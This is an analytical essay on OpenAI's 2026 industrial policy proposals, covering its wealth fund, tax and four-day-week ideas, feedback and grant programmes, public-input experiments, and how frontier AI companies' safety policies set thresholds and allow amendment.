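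Prospect also suggests that AI companies may be offering the fund to keep regulators away, and raises the possibility that it is a bribe. The companies' motives are hard to establish, but the conflict of interest would exist whatever they were, because a government that owned 5% of a company would lose money whenever it delayed one of that company's products.

### Taxes, safety nets and a shorter week

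OpenAI bases its case for tax reform on how the United States funds its welfare programmes. Social Security, the public pension system, depends heavily on payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, these taxes will raise less. Suppose a firm replaces $5 million of annual wages with software. At the combined payroll tax rate of 15.3%, Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people, together lose about $765,000 a year, even if the firm's profits rise by the full $5 million.

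OpenAI mentions several options, including higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" and "taxes related to automated labor". It pairs these with tax incentives for firms that keep and retrain their workers. A legislature could follow this advice and raise a great deal of money from OpenAI or almost none, depending partly on which taxes it chose. A fast-growing company that spends everything it earns on data centres may have little corporate income to tax for years, whereas a tax on automated labour could raise money from it much sooner.

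On safety nets, OpenAI first wants existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, to work properly. Governments would then define extra support, such as cash, training or wage insurance, that expands automatically when disruption from AI passes a set threshold. Legislators wouldn't have to agree on a rescue package in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

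Disruption caused specifically by AI is also hard to measure. If unemployment rises from 4% to 7% during a recession in which many firms are also adopting AI, economists may argue for years about how much of the rise AI caused. OpenAI proposes investing in clear, real-time measurement of AI's effects, according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. A legislature could avoid the dispute by tying support to unemployment itself, as Schelling's employer pays commission on sales because he can't observe effort. Workers who lost their jobs for other reasons would also get the support, which would cost more but might be fairer.

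The best-known workplace idea is a shorter week. OpenAI wants employers and unions to have incentives to run "time-bound 32-hour/four-day workweek pilots with no loss in pay", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. The pilots must "hold output and service levels constant". Employers could make a successful trial permanent or turn the saved hours into paid time off.

The condition on output is demanding. To keep output the same after moving from 40 hours to 32, workers must produce 25% more per hour. If AI raised hourly output by only 10%, they would still need to work about 36 hours, and a 32-hour trial would fail. The pilots would therefore work best in jobs where AI had already raised hourly output substantially, and would be least useful in jobs such as nursing, where a patient needs someone present at all hours.

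This is still one of the clearest proposals in the paper. It specifies the hours, the pay and the test of success, and an employer could start next month. OpenAI has made three undertakings, but none is to run a pilot among its own staff.

### Audits, corporate governance and the federal blueprint

OpenAI proposes to develop audit standards, help a network of auditors form, and "prepare for a future" in which some models must undergo audits before and after release. The requirement would cover "a narrow set of highly capable models that pose national security risks". Keeping the set narrow makes sense because audits take time and expert staff, and a small company that adapts an existing model for dentists shouldn't face the same process as a company training a frontier model.

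However, someone has to decide which models must be audited, and audits are partly meant to find out whether a model poses a national security risk. A developer that can exempt models it judges safe may skip the audits that are needed most, those of models whose dangers it has missed. A rule based on something measurable in advance, such as the computing power used in training, would avoid this circularity, though it would sometimes cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

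The governance proposal is even vaguer. It doesn't specify whom a company should answer to or what should happen when the public interest and the company's profits conflict. A company whose controlling foundation can dismiss its chief executive could claim to have embedded public-interest accountability, but so could one with a powerless advisory council that meets twice a year. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation already controls its business, so OpenAI could argue that it has done what it recommends.

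OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, asks the US government for a durable federal framework that builds on existing voluntary commitments and on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its main element is a mandatory evaluation before release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which published a marked-up version of the text. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, would carry out the evaluation. This is progress towards a rule that could bind OpenAI, because the April paper left compulsory audits to an unspecified future.

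The Institute for Security and Technology found two weaknesses. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without a result. Suppose the deadline were six weeks and an evaluation took five. If three companies each submitted a model in the same week and CAISI had staff for only one evaluation at a time, two of them could release their models unevaluated. The rule's strength would depend on CAISI's budget, which Congress could cut without amending the law.

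The second weakness is in the definitions. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", which determines how the provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability apply. The institute also compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the language of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. OpenAI could reasonably leave some definitions to legislators or regulators, but until someone supplied them, companies wouldn't know what they had to report.

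The other resilience ideas made less progress. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI says that policymakers should "begin considering" ideas such as containment playbooks and incident reporting. The agenda also mentions the company's voluntary agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. *The Participation Economy*, which OpenAI explicitly addresses to ministers of the G20, the group of large economies, would also require governments to act. It says they can combine affordable access to AI with practical training and set clear rules for permissions, human review and accountability.

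### What companies offered to do themselves

OpenAI's earlier economic blueprint, *AI in America* (January 2025), was mainly about how the United States could build more AI and stay ahead. In it, the company named chips, data, energy and talent as "the keys to winning on AI". It also described developers as AI's "Main Street" and predicted that they would thrive if the country got its policies right. By April 2026 OpenAI was also writing about how to share the proceeds, and it conceded that the gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI".

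Requests for public support for building AI continued in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House science office about how the federal government could help reach 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors. The letter asked for investment in manufacturing, fewer or more modern energy regulations, money to train workers, and more use of AI by federal agencies. OpenAI said it was doing its part through Stargate, its programme of giant data centres, for which it had already announced six sites. This was hardly a concession, since building data centres is also part of its business.

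A workforce blueprint from the same month contains a firmer promise. OpenAI (2025) said it would help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030 through its certification programme. This promise has a named party, a number and a date, which no proposal in the April paper has. But "help" and "improve" are weak words. If 10 million people each completed a half-hour lesson, the company could say it had kept its promise, though an employer might see no difference. OpenAI had also already reported more than 2 million people using its online academy, so some progress was likely even without the promise.

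The clearest promises to pay concern electricity. Data centres use so much power that utilities may have to build new power stations and lines for them, and other customers may share the cost. In January 2026 OpenAI wrote that across its Stargate plans "we commit to paying our own way on energy", as quoted by Bisnow. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) explained that each campus could do this by funding new power generation, transmission and storage, or by covering the grid upgrades it required. OpenAI said that in Wisconsin its partners were underwriting all of the infrastructure investment.

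Part of this promise is easy to check. If a utility builds a $100 million substation for a data centre and the company pays for it, the utility's accounts will show the payment. OpenAI's promise that its operations wouldn't increase people's electricity prices is harder to check. A new data centre may raise demand across a region and push up the wholesale price of power by 2%, while a cold winter and a gas shortage push it up by another 8%. A household would see a single increase of about 10% and couldn't tell how much of it the data centre had caused. OpenAI also said that it would tailor the commitment to each region. This is sensible because grids differ, but it leaves OpenAI free to offer some places less.

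Microsoft had made a similar pledge a week earlier. The timing fits Amodei's account of how one company's good practice puts pressure on its rivals, but it is weak evidence because both companies faced the same public concern about electricity bills.

On 4 March 2026 several companies, including Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that they agreed to secure their own power for data centres, pay for the power lines and other infrastructure this required, and hire locally. These commitments are fairly specific, but the White House set up no mechanism to check on them, and some consumer and environmental advocates called the agreement "unenforceable". A resident whose bill went up would have to turn to another authority, such as the state regulator that approves electricity prices.

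A month later OpenAI included the same idea in its industrial policy paper. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* (2026) summarised the paper as proposing that AI data centres pay their own energy costs and generate local tax revenue. The paper therefore recommended that the whole industry do what OpenAI had already promised to do, which would place a new expectation on rivals without adding to OpenAI's own commitments.

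Anthropic's own promise, made in September 2026, was about safety: it would admit outside evaluators. The most definite figure for sharing AI's economic gains from either Anthropic's or OpenAI's chief executive is Sam Altman's 5%, which did not appear in a policy paper.

### How critics and supporters responded

The harshest criticism in Fortune's report on the paper's reception came from Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, who called the paper cover for "regulatory nihilism". The charge is that a company can look responsible by discussing grand reforms for the distant future while resisting the modest rules proposed today. OpenAI's record gives this some support. An essay in Tech Policy Press contrasts the company's call for audits and incident reporting with its opposition in 2024 to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of advanced models and made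 them liable for catastrophic harms. But a company might oppose one bill because of its details and still favour regulation in general. The federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June, which includes compulsory evaluations, also counts against the strongest form of the charge, though readers in April could not have seen it.

Paul Nemitz, a European specialist in technology law, objects that the paper is non-binding and does not address antitrust, the body of law that restrains monopolies. The omission matters because OpenAI itself worries about profits concentrating in a few firms. Most of the paper's economic proposals would apply after that had happened, by taxing the winners or giving citizens a share of their returns. Antitrust law can be used earlier, to stop a merger or prevent a dominant company from shutting out its rivals. It might not be enough, since few companies could afford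 to train a frontier model anyway, but the paper could have discussed it among its 20 ideas.

Soribel Feliz, an AI policy adviser also quoted by Fortune, says the gap is between naming solutions and building the mechanisms to deliver them. For the wealth fund, for example, OpenAI says who would benefit and what kinds of assets the fund might hold, but proposes no rule for paying money in and no institution to run it. Even a rough rule, such as a fixed percentage of shares from any company above a certain size, would have given economists and legislators something to test.

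Salvaggio regards the paper as marketing, a "policymercial" from a company facing stronger competition and preparing to go public. A company that says society needs a new social contract because of its product is also telling investors that the product will be extraordinarily powerful. This explains why OpenAI might want to publish such a paper, but it doesn't affect whether a wealth fund or portable pension is a good idea.

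In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, written for the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) praises the proposals that would remove regulation and rejects those for central planning and redistribution as old ideas that have already failed. Feliz would like OpenAI to work out the mechanisms in more detail, whereas Nicastro objects to redistribution itself and would presumably like the paper less if it included a detailed plan for it.

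Fortune reported that Lucia Velasco, an economist, and Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, credited OpenAI with helping to set the agenda and with being more concrete in this paper than in earlier texts. The paper is more concrete about public policy, where a government could develop the ideas for 32-hour pilots and automatic safety nets. But it is no more concrete about OpenAI's own obligations, since the workforce blueprint six months earlier had a number and a deadline.

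Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* advised readers to be wary of the company's self-interest, but judged its paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything public bodies had produced. That may be as much because public bodies have proposed so little as because OpenAI's paper is strong. The paper could also set the agenda, because legislators who have no plan of their own when AI starts to displace workers may adopt OpenAI's, including its omissions.

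Nick Vincent, writing in Data Leverage, liked many of the ideas and suggested ways to pursue them without waiting for OpenAI or Congress. When an employer introduces a new AI system, its workers produce data on where the system succeeds and fails, and developers need such data to improve their models. Workers could use this data as "hard leverage" to win a say in how the employer uses AI. Audits would help in a similar way by showing customers which products deserve their data. Vincent's suggestion addresses Feliz's complaint better than the paper does, because it identifies people with a reason to act and something to bargain with. It would work only where workers can withhold the data, and many employers own what their staff produce at work.

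Before the critics wrote, OpenAI had answered most of their points by presenting the ideas as exploratory and inviting people to challenge them or "choose among" them "through the democratic process". Altman told the news site Axios that the paper was a starting point and not a prescription, according to The Next Web.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the public policies lack detail. An AI company shouldn't set its own tax rate or decide alone who gets unemployment benefits. If OpenAI had published draft statutes, critics could more fairly have accused it of writing its own rules. It is a weaker answer to Nemitz. Voters can choose an idea that isn't on OpenAI's list, but a company that starts a debate about concentrated profits has some influence over which remedies people discuss, and it can keep lobbying once the debate reaches a legislature.

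The answer doesn't cover decisions OpenAI can already make itself. The company can hire an auditor, try a 32-hour week or set out the terms on which it would give up 5% of its shares without waiting for an election. It could have left the tax rate to Congress and still told the public which of the 20 ideas it would adopt itself, and by when.

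## Feedback channels and pilot programmes

In April 2026, OpenAI itself committed to a feedback inbox, fellowships and grants, and discussions in Washington. These measures are cheap and quick to set up, and they can improve a proposal if its authors are willing to learn. How much influence they give outsiders depends on who decides what to do with the comments and results.

### What outsiders gain by being asked

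A feedback channel lets outsiders send views to a company that keeps the decision for itself. Suppose a nurse emails OpenAI to say that a four-day week won't work on her ward. Someone at the company has to open the message, group it with others on the same subject and pass the point to whoever drafts policy, who may change the proposal or leave it alone. The company may then publish a summary of what it heard and explain what it rejected. The nurse controls none of these steps, and if nothing changes, she can't tell whether the company considered her point and disagreed or never read it.

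Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in its programmes for poor neighbourhoods, ranked such arrangements in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969). Its eight rungs are ordered by how much power citizens have over the outcome. The equivalents at an AI company are illustrative examples.

| Rung | What citizens can do | An equivalent at an AI company |
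|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Users elect the body that sets a chatbot's rules |
| 7. Delegated power | Outvote or veto officials | An outside panel can block a release |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | The company and a union must both agree to a new system |
| 5. Placation | Sit on a committee whose advice officials may reject | An advisory council |
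| 4. Consultation | Give their views | A feedback inbox |
| 3. Informing | Receive information | A published policy paper |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to cure their attitudes | A course to rid the public of its fear of AI |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a decision already made | A forum that exists to applaud a launch |

On Arnstein's ladder, citizens share the right to decide only from partnership upwards. Arnstein accepted that consultation could be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but she called it a sham when used alone, because citizens had no assurance that anyone would take their ideas into account. She also warned against measuring participation by how many people came to a meeting or answered a questionnaire. OpenAI's figure of more than 400 responses measures participation in this way.

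A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder is not always better, though. She was writing about residents whose streets the government planned to rebuild, so it was fairly clear who deserved a say. Almost everyone has some stake in AI, and 400 people who chose to email OpenAI have no mandate to set a tax rate. Consultation is a much weaker offer on matters OpenAI already decides, such as how its models behave. The April paper called for structured public input on model behaviour too, and Salvaggio objected that OpenAI "could implement this tomorrow" without asking governments to act.

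### The inbox and the Washington office

OpenAI opened the inbox on 6 April and announced on 9 June that it had stopped taking submissions. Its promise to be "welcoming and organizing feedback" committed it to sorting the messages but not to publishing or answering them. On 28 October, OpenAI's page for the paper still carried the closing notice and had no summary of the responses. A summary would have taken little staff time. At 15 minutes a message, one employee could read 400 messages in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

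It is unclear how many of the 400 responses were feedback. In its June notice, OpenAI said it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing potential grant recipients. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also reported that more than 400 people and organisations had answered its call for grant proposals. Grant applicants had to use a separate portal, which stayed open until 28 June. The two totals may be similar by coincidence, or OpenAI may have reported the same total twice, in which case many of the responses were grant applications. A short breakdown of the responses would resolve this.

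A consultation can be more open than this and still leave the decision with the body that runs it. In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, examines submissions from technology companies, venture capital firms, universities and civil society groups. The White House still wrote the plan, so this too was consultation in Arnstein's sense. But outsiders could compare what each group had asked for with what the government adopted, which they cannot do with the feedback sent to OpenAI.

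OpenAI's policy did change while the inbox was open. By June it wanted compulsory evaluations soon rather than at some future time, but it did not credit the feedback for the change. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) instead presents the national framework as building on an emerging consensus in state safety laws. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) issued the same day, 3 June, repeated four economic ideas from April: portable benefits, tax modernisation, public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets. Some emails may have influenced the drafters without acknowledgement, but no announced change can be traced to the inbox.

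Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, reported the plan for OpenAI's Washington office, which the company calls the Workshop, nine months before the paper appeared. The article described a policy hub combined with a showroom, where officials, teachers and nonprofits could get training and sometimes early previews of products. OpenAI also hoped to win government customers there and to help shape regulation. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Albergotti that the company's technology was "our best lobbyist". By May 2026 OpenAI had leased about 14,500 square feet, with few desks and many demonstration stations, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom For Power Brokers* (2026), which relied on local press reports.

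Discussions that OpenAI hosts can be serious, but the company picks the subjects and the guests. Its public calendar for July to December 2026 lists in-person events on biodefence, cybersecurity and careers in infrastructure, all of which overlap with the paper's themes. None of their titles refers to the paper, and the calendar gives no venue for most of them. Another OpenAI event, *The Infrastructure Race*, had speakers from OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle, three companies that gain when the country builds more data centres. OpenAI may well have held the discussions it promised, since private meetings wouldn't appear on a public calendar. Outsiders still cannot learn what the guests told the company or whether it listened.

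### Fourteen grants

The grants are much better documented publicly. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), the call for applications, opened on 12 May. Applicants had to identify a proposal in the April paper that their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge", explain their methods and submit a budget. OpenAI invited criticism, but mainly of ideas it had already proposed. An economist who wanted to study whether governments should break up dominant AI companies would have struggled to name a matching proposal, because the paper doesn't discuss antitrust.

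On 17 August OpenAI named 14 winning projects in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. They share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits, run for six months and report in 2027. OpenAI named no outside judges, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reported that OpenAI had judged the proposals on feasibility, cost and responsible implementation.

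An equal split would give each project about $71,000 in cash and up to the same amount in credits. If a researcher costs an institute $140,000 a year including overheads, the cash pays for one researcher for the six months. The sum is tiny for OpenAI. Albergotti wrote in July 2025 that the company was on track for more than $12 billion in revenue that year. The $1 million in cash is 0.008% of $12 billion, or about 44 minutes of revenue. Counting the credits at full price doubles this to 0.017%, or about an hour and a half. OpenAI's revenue has grown since then, so the true share is smaller.

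Several of these small grants nevertheless address gaps that critics found in the April paper. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and the more liberal Urban Institute will develop scenarios of low, moderate and high disruption and connect observable warning signs to policy responses. Their work could supply the thresholds missing from OpenAI's adaptive safety nets. The Progressive Policy Institute will prototype "livelihood insurance", which would pay out after broad changes in an occupation, without requiring workers to prove that AI specifically caused their job loss. The Tax Foundation will assess ways of taxing an economy in which less income comes from wages, and the European Centre for International Political Economy will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other models.

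Other projects are less closely related to the paper's main economic proposals. Yonsei University in Seoul will use AI to analyse the records of South Korea's National Assembly and assess how well legislators oversee the government. A São Paulo hospital will run a controlled evaluation of software that organises patients' records, using synthetic or de-identified data. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will simulate how households respond to government payments and compare the predictions with how households responded to past policies. These last two are pilots in the usual sense, because they test something. Most of the 14 projects will produce reports, frameworks or working groups, and none will introduce a four-day week, pay a cash benefit or carry out a safety audit.

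OpenAI presents the awards as following through on its April commitment, which is fair for the grants. But that commitment set a maximum of $100,000 and no minimum, number of grants, deadline or method of selection. A single $5,000 grant would have satisfied it and left applicants no grounds for complaint, so OpenAI deserves praise for doing far more. The wording on credits was also loose. A reader could have taken "up to $1 million" as the limit for each grant, but in August it was the limit for all 14 together.

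There is less evidence of the promised fellowships. The call in May was for grants only, and in August OpenAI named organisations but no individual fellows. One grantee, the Council on Strategic Risks, will use fellowship training to teach national-security professionals about frontier AI, but that is its own project. OpenAI announced a separate Safety Fellowship in April, which doesn't appear to be the programme promised for industrial policy. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, described it as technical work on subjects such as robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Waters also noted that OpenAI had not explained how the fellows' findings would enter its product decisions.

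### Earlier trials of public input

OpenAI had run a similar programme three years earlier. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. The cash total of $1 million was the same as in 2026, though OpenAI was a far smaller company in 2023. According to Harvard University's notice to its own researchers, *OpenAI, Inc. Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), each team had to build a prototype that engaged at least 500 participants and publish a report. OpenAI did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, at least at first.

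Nearly 1,000 teams applied for grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winners built tools such as video interfaces for deliberation and platforms where crowds could audit AI models. Maginative's *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say* reported that the teams found people changed their minds often, so organisers would need to ask them repeatedly. It also reported that the participants the teams reached tended to be more optimistic about AI than the general public, and that polarised groups were hard to bring to agreement. The same problems probably affected the 2026 inbox, whose correspondents had heard about an AI company's policy paper and cared enough to write.

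VentureBeat asked at the time whether the exercise was more than public relations. OpenAI responded by forming a Collective Alignment team, which, Silicon Republic reported, planned to run pilots that would build the grantees' prototypes into the way the company steers its models. The most concrete result came in August 2025. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how it intends them to behave. It revised the Spec on some points where participants disagreed with it and left others unchanged. Participants did influence the Spec, more than two years after the first grants, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

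Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write one in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants used Polis, an online tool on which people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, kept statements with broad support and rewrote them as principles. The ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped by about 50% with those in the one Anthropic's staff had written.

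Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in "Collective Constitutional AI" (2024) that the two performed about equally well in language and mathematics, while the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories. Few organisers of public consultations build what the public asked for and then measure how it works. The finding is evidence against one possible excuse for ignoring the public, that its principles would make the model worse.

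When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added only one principle drawn from this research, on respect for disability rights. The participants had no right to have their other principles adopted, or to object if Anthropic later rewrote the constitution. The project was a consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though an unusually careful one.

### When a pilot leads to a decision

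A pilot programme is a trial limited in time, money or scope, run to learn something before deciding on a lasting arrangement. Many pilots end with a report and no decision. Five conditions make a decision more likely, and a trial of the four-day week shows how they work together.

Suppose an AI company tries a 32-hour week with 200 of its support staff for six months. Before the trial starts, it writes down one question: can the team handle the same number of customers without a fall in quality? It also defines success as a drop of no more than 2% in resolved cases, with customer ratings staying within a tenth of a point of their old average. A university team with full access to the data publishes its analysis within 60 days, whatever it finds. The chief operating officer has agreed in writing to make the shorter week permanent if the trial meets both targets.

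Fixing the question and the measure beforehand helps prevent a company from picking whichever result suits it. Suppose the shorter week has no effect, and the company checks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company free to choose its measure afterwards could therefore usually report a success. If it didn't want the shorter week, it could use the same method to report a failure.

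The independent evaluator matters because the people who designed a scheme want it to work, and publication lets others check the evaluator. Companies most often leave out the written agreement. Without it, a company could return to 40 hours even if the trial succeeded on every measure. The agreement needn't always require adoption. For a complicated policy, it may be wiser to require a named person to publish a decision, with reasons, by a fixed date, so that people at least know who rejected the policy and why.

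| Condition | Democratic Inputs (2023) | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Industrial policy grants (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question fixed beforehand | Broad: how the public could set rules for AI | Clear: how a model trained on the public's principles compares | Each grantee sets its own |
| Measure of success | 500 participants, a measure of size | Standard tests of ability and bias | Differs by project |
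| Independent evaluator | None named | None; the organisers ran the tests | None named for the programme |
| Publication | Required | Done | Results due in 2027 |
| Party bound to act | None | None | None |

The bottom row is understandable for much of the 2026 programme, since OpenAI can't promise that Congress will adopt a new benefits system. But the Institute for Security and Technology, another grantee, will define warning signs that an AI system's self-improvement is getting out of control and specify when companies and governments should respond. OpenAI could promise today to test that framework on its own systems or explain publicly why it won't.

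### The case for trying things out

Pilots are most valuable when a mistake would be hard to reverse. For example, livelihood insurance could pay out when employment in an occupation falls by 10%. That trigger might miss workers who keep their jobs but lose hours, and it might pay out every winter to builders who will be back at work in spring. Researchers could find both faults by testing the rule on past employment records, at a cost of a few tens of thousands of dollars. If a legislature wrote the 10% into law first, correcting it would take another law, and by then the people who benefited from the error would be lobbying to keep it.

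However, small trials can miss large effects. A tax on automated labour changes where companies invest, but taxing 50 firms for six months would not show this, because the firms would wait for the trial to end. Workers also treat a temporary benefit differently from a permanent one, and few would leave a job to retrain if the income stopped after six months. Pilots are therefore better for testing administration, costs and the wording of rules than for predicting how a whole economy will respond. For taxes and wealth funds, legislators would probably learn more by comparing places that already have them.

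Critics of pilots worry more about delay. A company that doesn't want an outside auditor can fund a study of auditing and respond to every demand by saying that research is under way. OpenAI's grantees will report in 2027, about a year after the April paper, and they may recommend further research. But Congress doesn't need OpenAI's permission to act, and nobody has shown that a legislature postponed a bill to wait for the results. The criticism is stronger when the funder could act on its own. Setting a fixed end date for the pilot and requiring the funder to make a decision would address most of it.

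### Taking the company's money

Grants also give possible critics a financial tie to the company. The director of a funded organisation who hopes for a second grant may soften criticism without any threat or request from the company. The company can also reduce criticism by turning down the applicants most likely to embarrass it, even if those it funds write exactly what they believe.

Some evidence counts against the idea that the grants simply bought silence. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) noted that the American recipients came from across the political spectrum. One recipient, the Institute for Security and Technology, found weaknesses in OpenAI's June blueprint for federal regulation. Either OpenAI gave the grant to an existing critic, or the institute criticised the blueprint after receiving the grant. $71,000 is also too little for a large think tank to risk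 its reputation.

The hope of future funding may influence researchers more. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI plans to spend far more on the same subjects. NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption* described the $250 million, which is 250 times the cash in the August grants, as an initial commitment. Few other funders in the field can match this, so a researcher might hesitate to write a hostile report even if she has never taken money from OpenAI.

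Companies can reduce their influence over the work they fund by letting someone else choose the projects. In February OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the institute selects projects through its existing process, which OpenAI said its money would not influence. The contribution is about 22% of the fund's $34 million, so the fund could continue without it. Companies can also attach fewer conditions. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, about $307,000 each, and left them free to use any AI tool or none. Credits for OpenAI's models are more restrictive, because a researcher who wants to compare those models with a rival's must use other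 money to pay for the rival's.

Researchers can depend on an AI company for data as seriously as they depend on it for money. Since 2025, Anthropic's Economic Futures Program has offered researchers grants of up to $50,000 to study AI's effects on work. Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with Claude to estimate which occupational tasks people use it for. Economists value these figures because hardly anyone else has them. But Anthropic decides what to count and release, so a researcher who wants next year's data has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. That reason would be weaker if Anthropic published the data on a fixed schedule, under the same rules for every researcher.

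Grant terms can protect researchers in a similar way. A company could agree in writing that grantees may publish without its approval, that it will pay the full sum whatever they find, and that outsiders will judge any renewal application. OpenAI did not say in the call for applications or the August announcement whether its 14 grantees have such protections.

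## Company safety policies and the record of promises kept

Frontier AI companies make their most detailed promises about their own conduct in their safety policies, so these policies are a good place to check whether such promises are kept. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

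### From a threshold to a decision

A safety policy starts from capabilities that would make a model dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The baseline is a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if a rival's chatbot already offers the same help.

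Google DeepMind tests for these capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. Because a model can improve between tests, the company also sets an alert threshold below the level it considers dangerous. For example, its experts might consider a model dangerous once it solves 80 out of 100 problems in planning laboratory work, and set the alert at 65. If a model scored 66, the company would have to assess how close the model is to the danger level and prepare a response. It would usually strengthen safeguards, but if it decided that the model was still far from dangerous, it could raise the alert to 70 instead.

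The required safeguards are security measures, which stop people from stealing the model's weights, and deployment measures, such as monitoring, refusals and identity checks, which stop users from misusing the model. Google DeepMind grades its security on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. For deployment, its staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal body accepts or rejects the case.

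The policies differ most on what happens when safeguards are missing. Google DeepMind won't release a model to outsiders until an internal body is satisfied, but it can still use the model internally and develop it further without deployment safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for models with Critical capability. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

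Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave the most detailed account of what a company would do if it could not install the required safeguards at once. Anthropic would first use quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If that was not possible, it would replace a released model with a weaker one, or delete the weights of a model it could not secure. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

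Insiders make the final judgement at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately. Outside critics see this reliance on insiders as a weak point of the other two companies' policies too. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest revision, calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds little external accountability. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog AI Lab Watch complains that OpenAI generally sets no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company that promises effective safeguards but doesn't specify how often they may fail can approve almost any safeguard it builds.

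### Who may change the rules

A company can also rewrite a rule it finds inconvenient. The table compares the amendment clauses of three policies and the role each gives to competitors.

| Policy | Who may change it | Notice to the public | Role of competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the day the change takes effect | Can justify accepting more risk, or oblige Anthropic to match a rival's safeguards |
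| OpenAI, version 2 | An internal safety group recommends changes; the company's leadership decides | No set period | Can justify weaker safeguards, on stated conditions |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes | No set period | Counts when the company judges whether a risk is acceptable |

None of the three companies needs an outsider's consent to amend its safety policy. The closest thing to an outside check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management and chooses some of its directors. The board must consult the Trust about amendments but does not need its approval.

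Anthropic has also shortened the notice it must give of policy changes. Version 2.2 required it to publish a new policy before any changes took effect, but set no minimum notice period. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows publication on the same day, so the company no longer has to give any advance notice.

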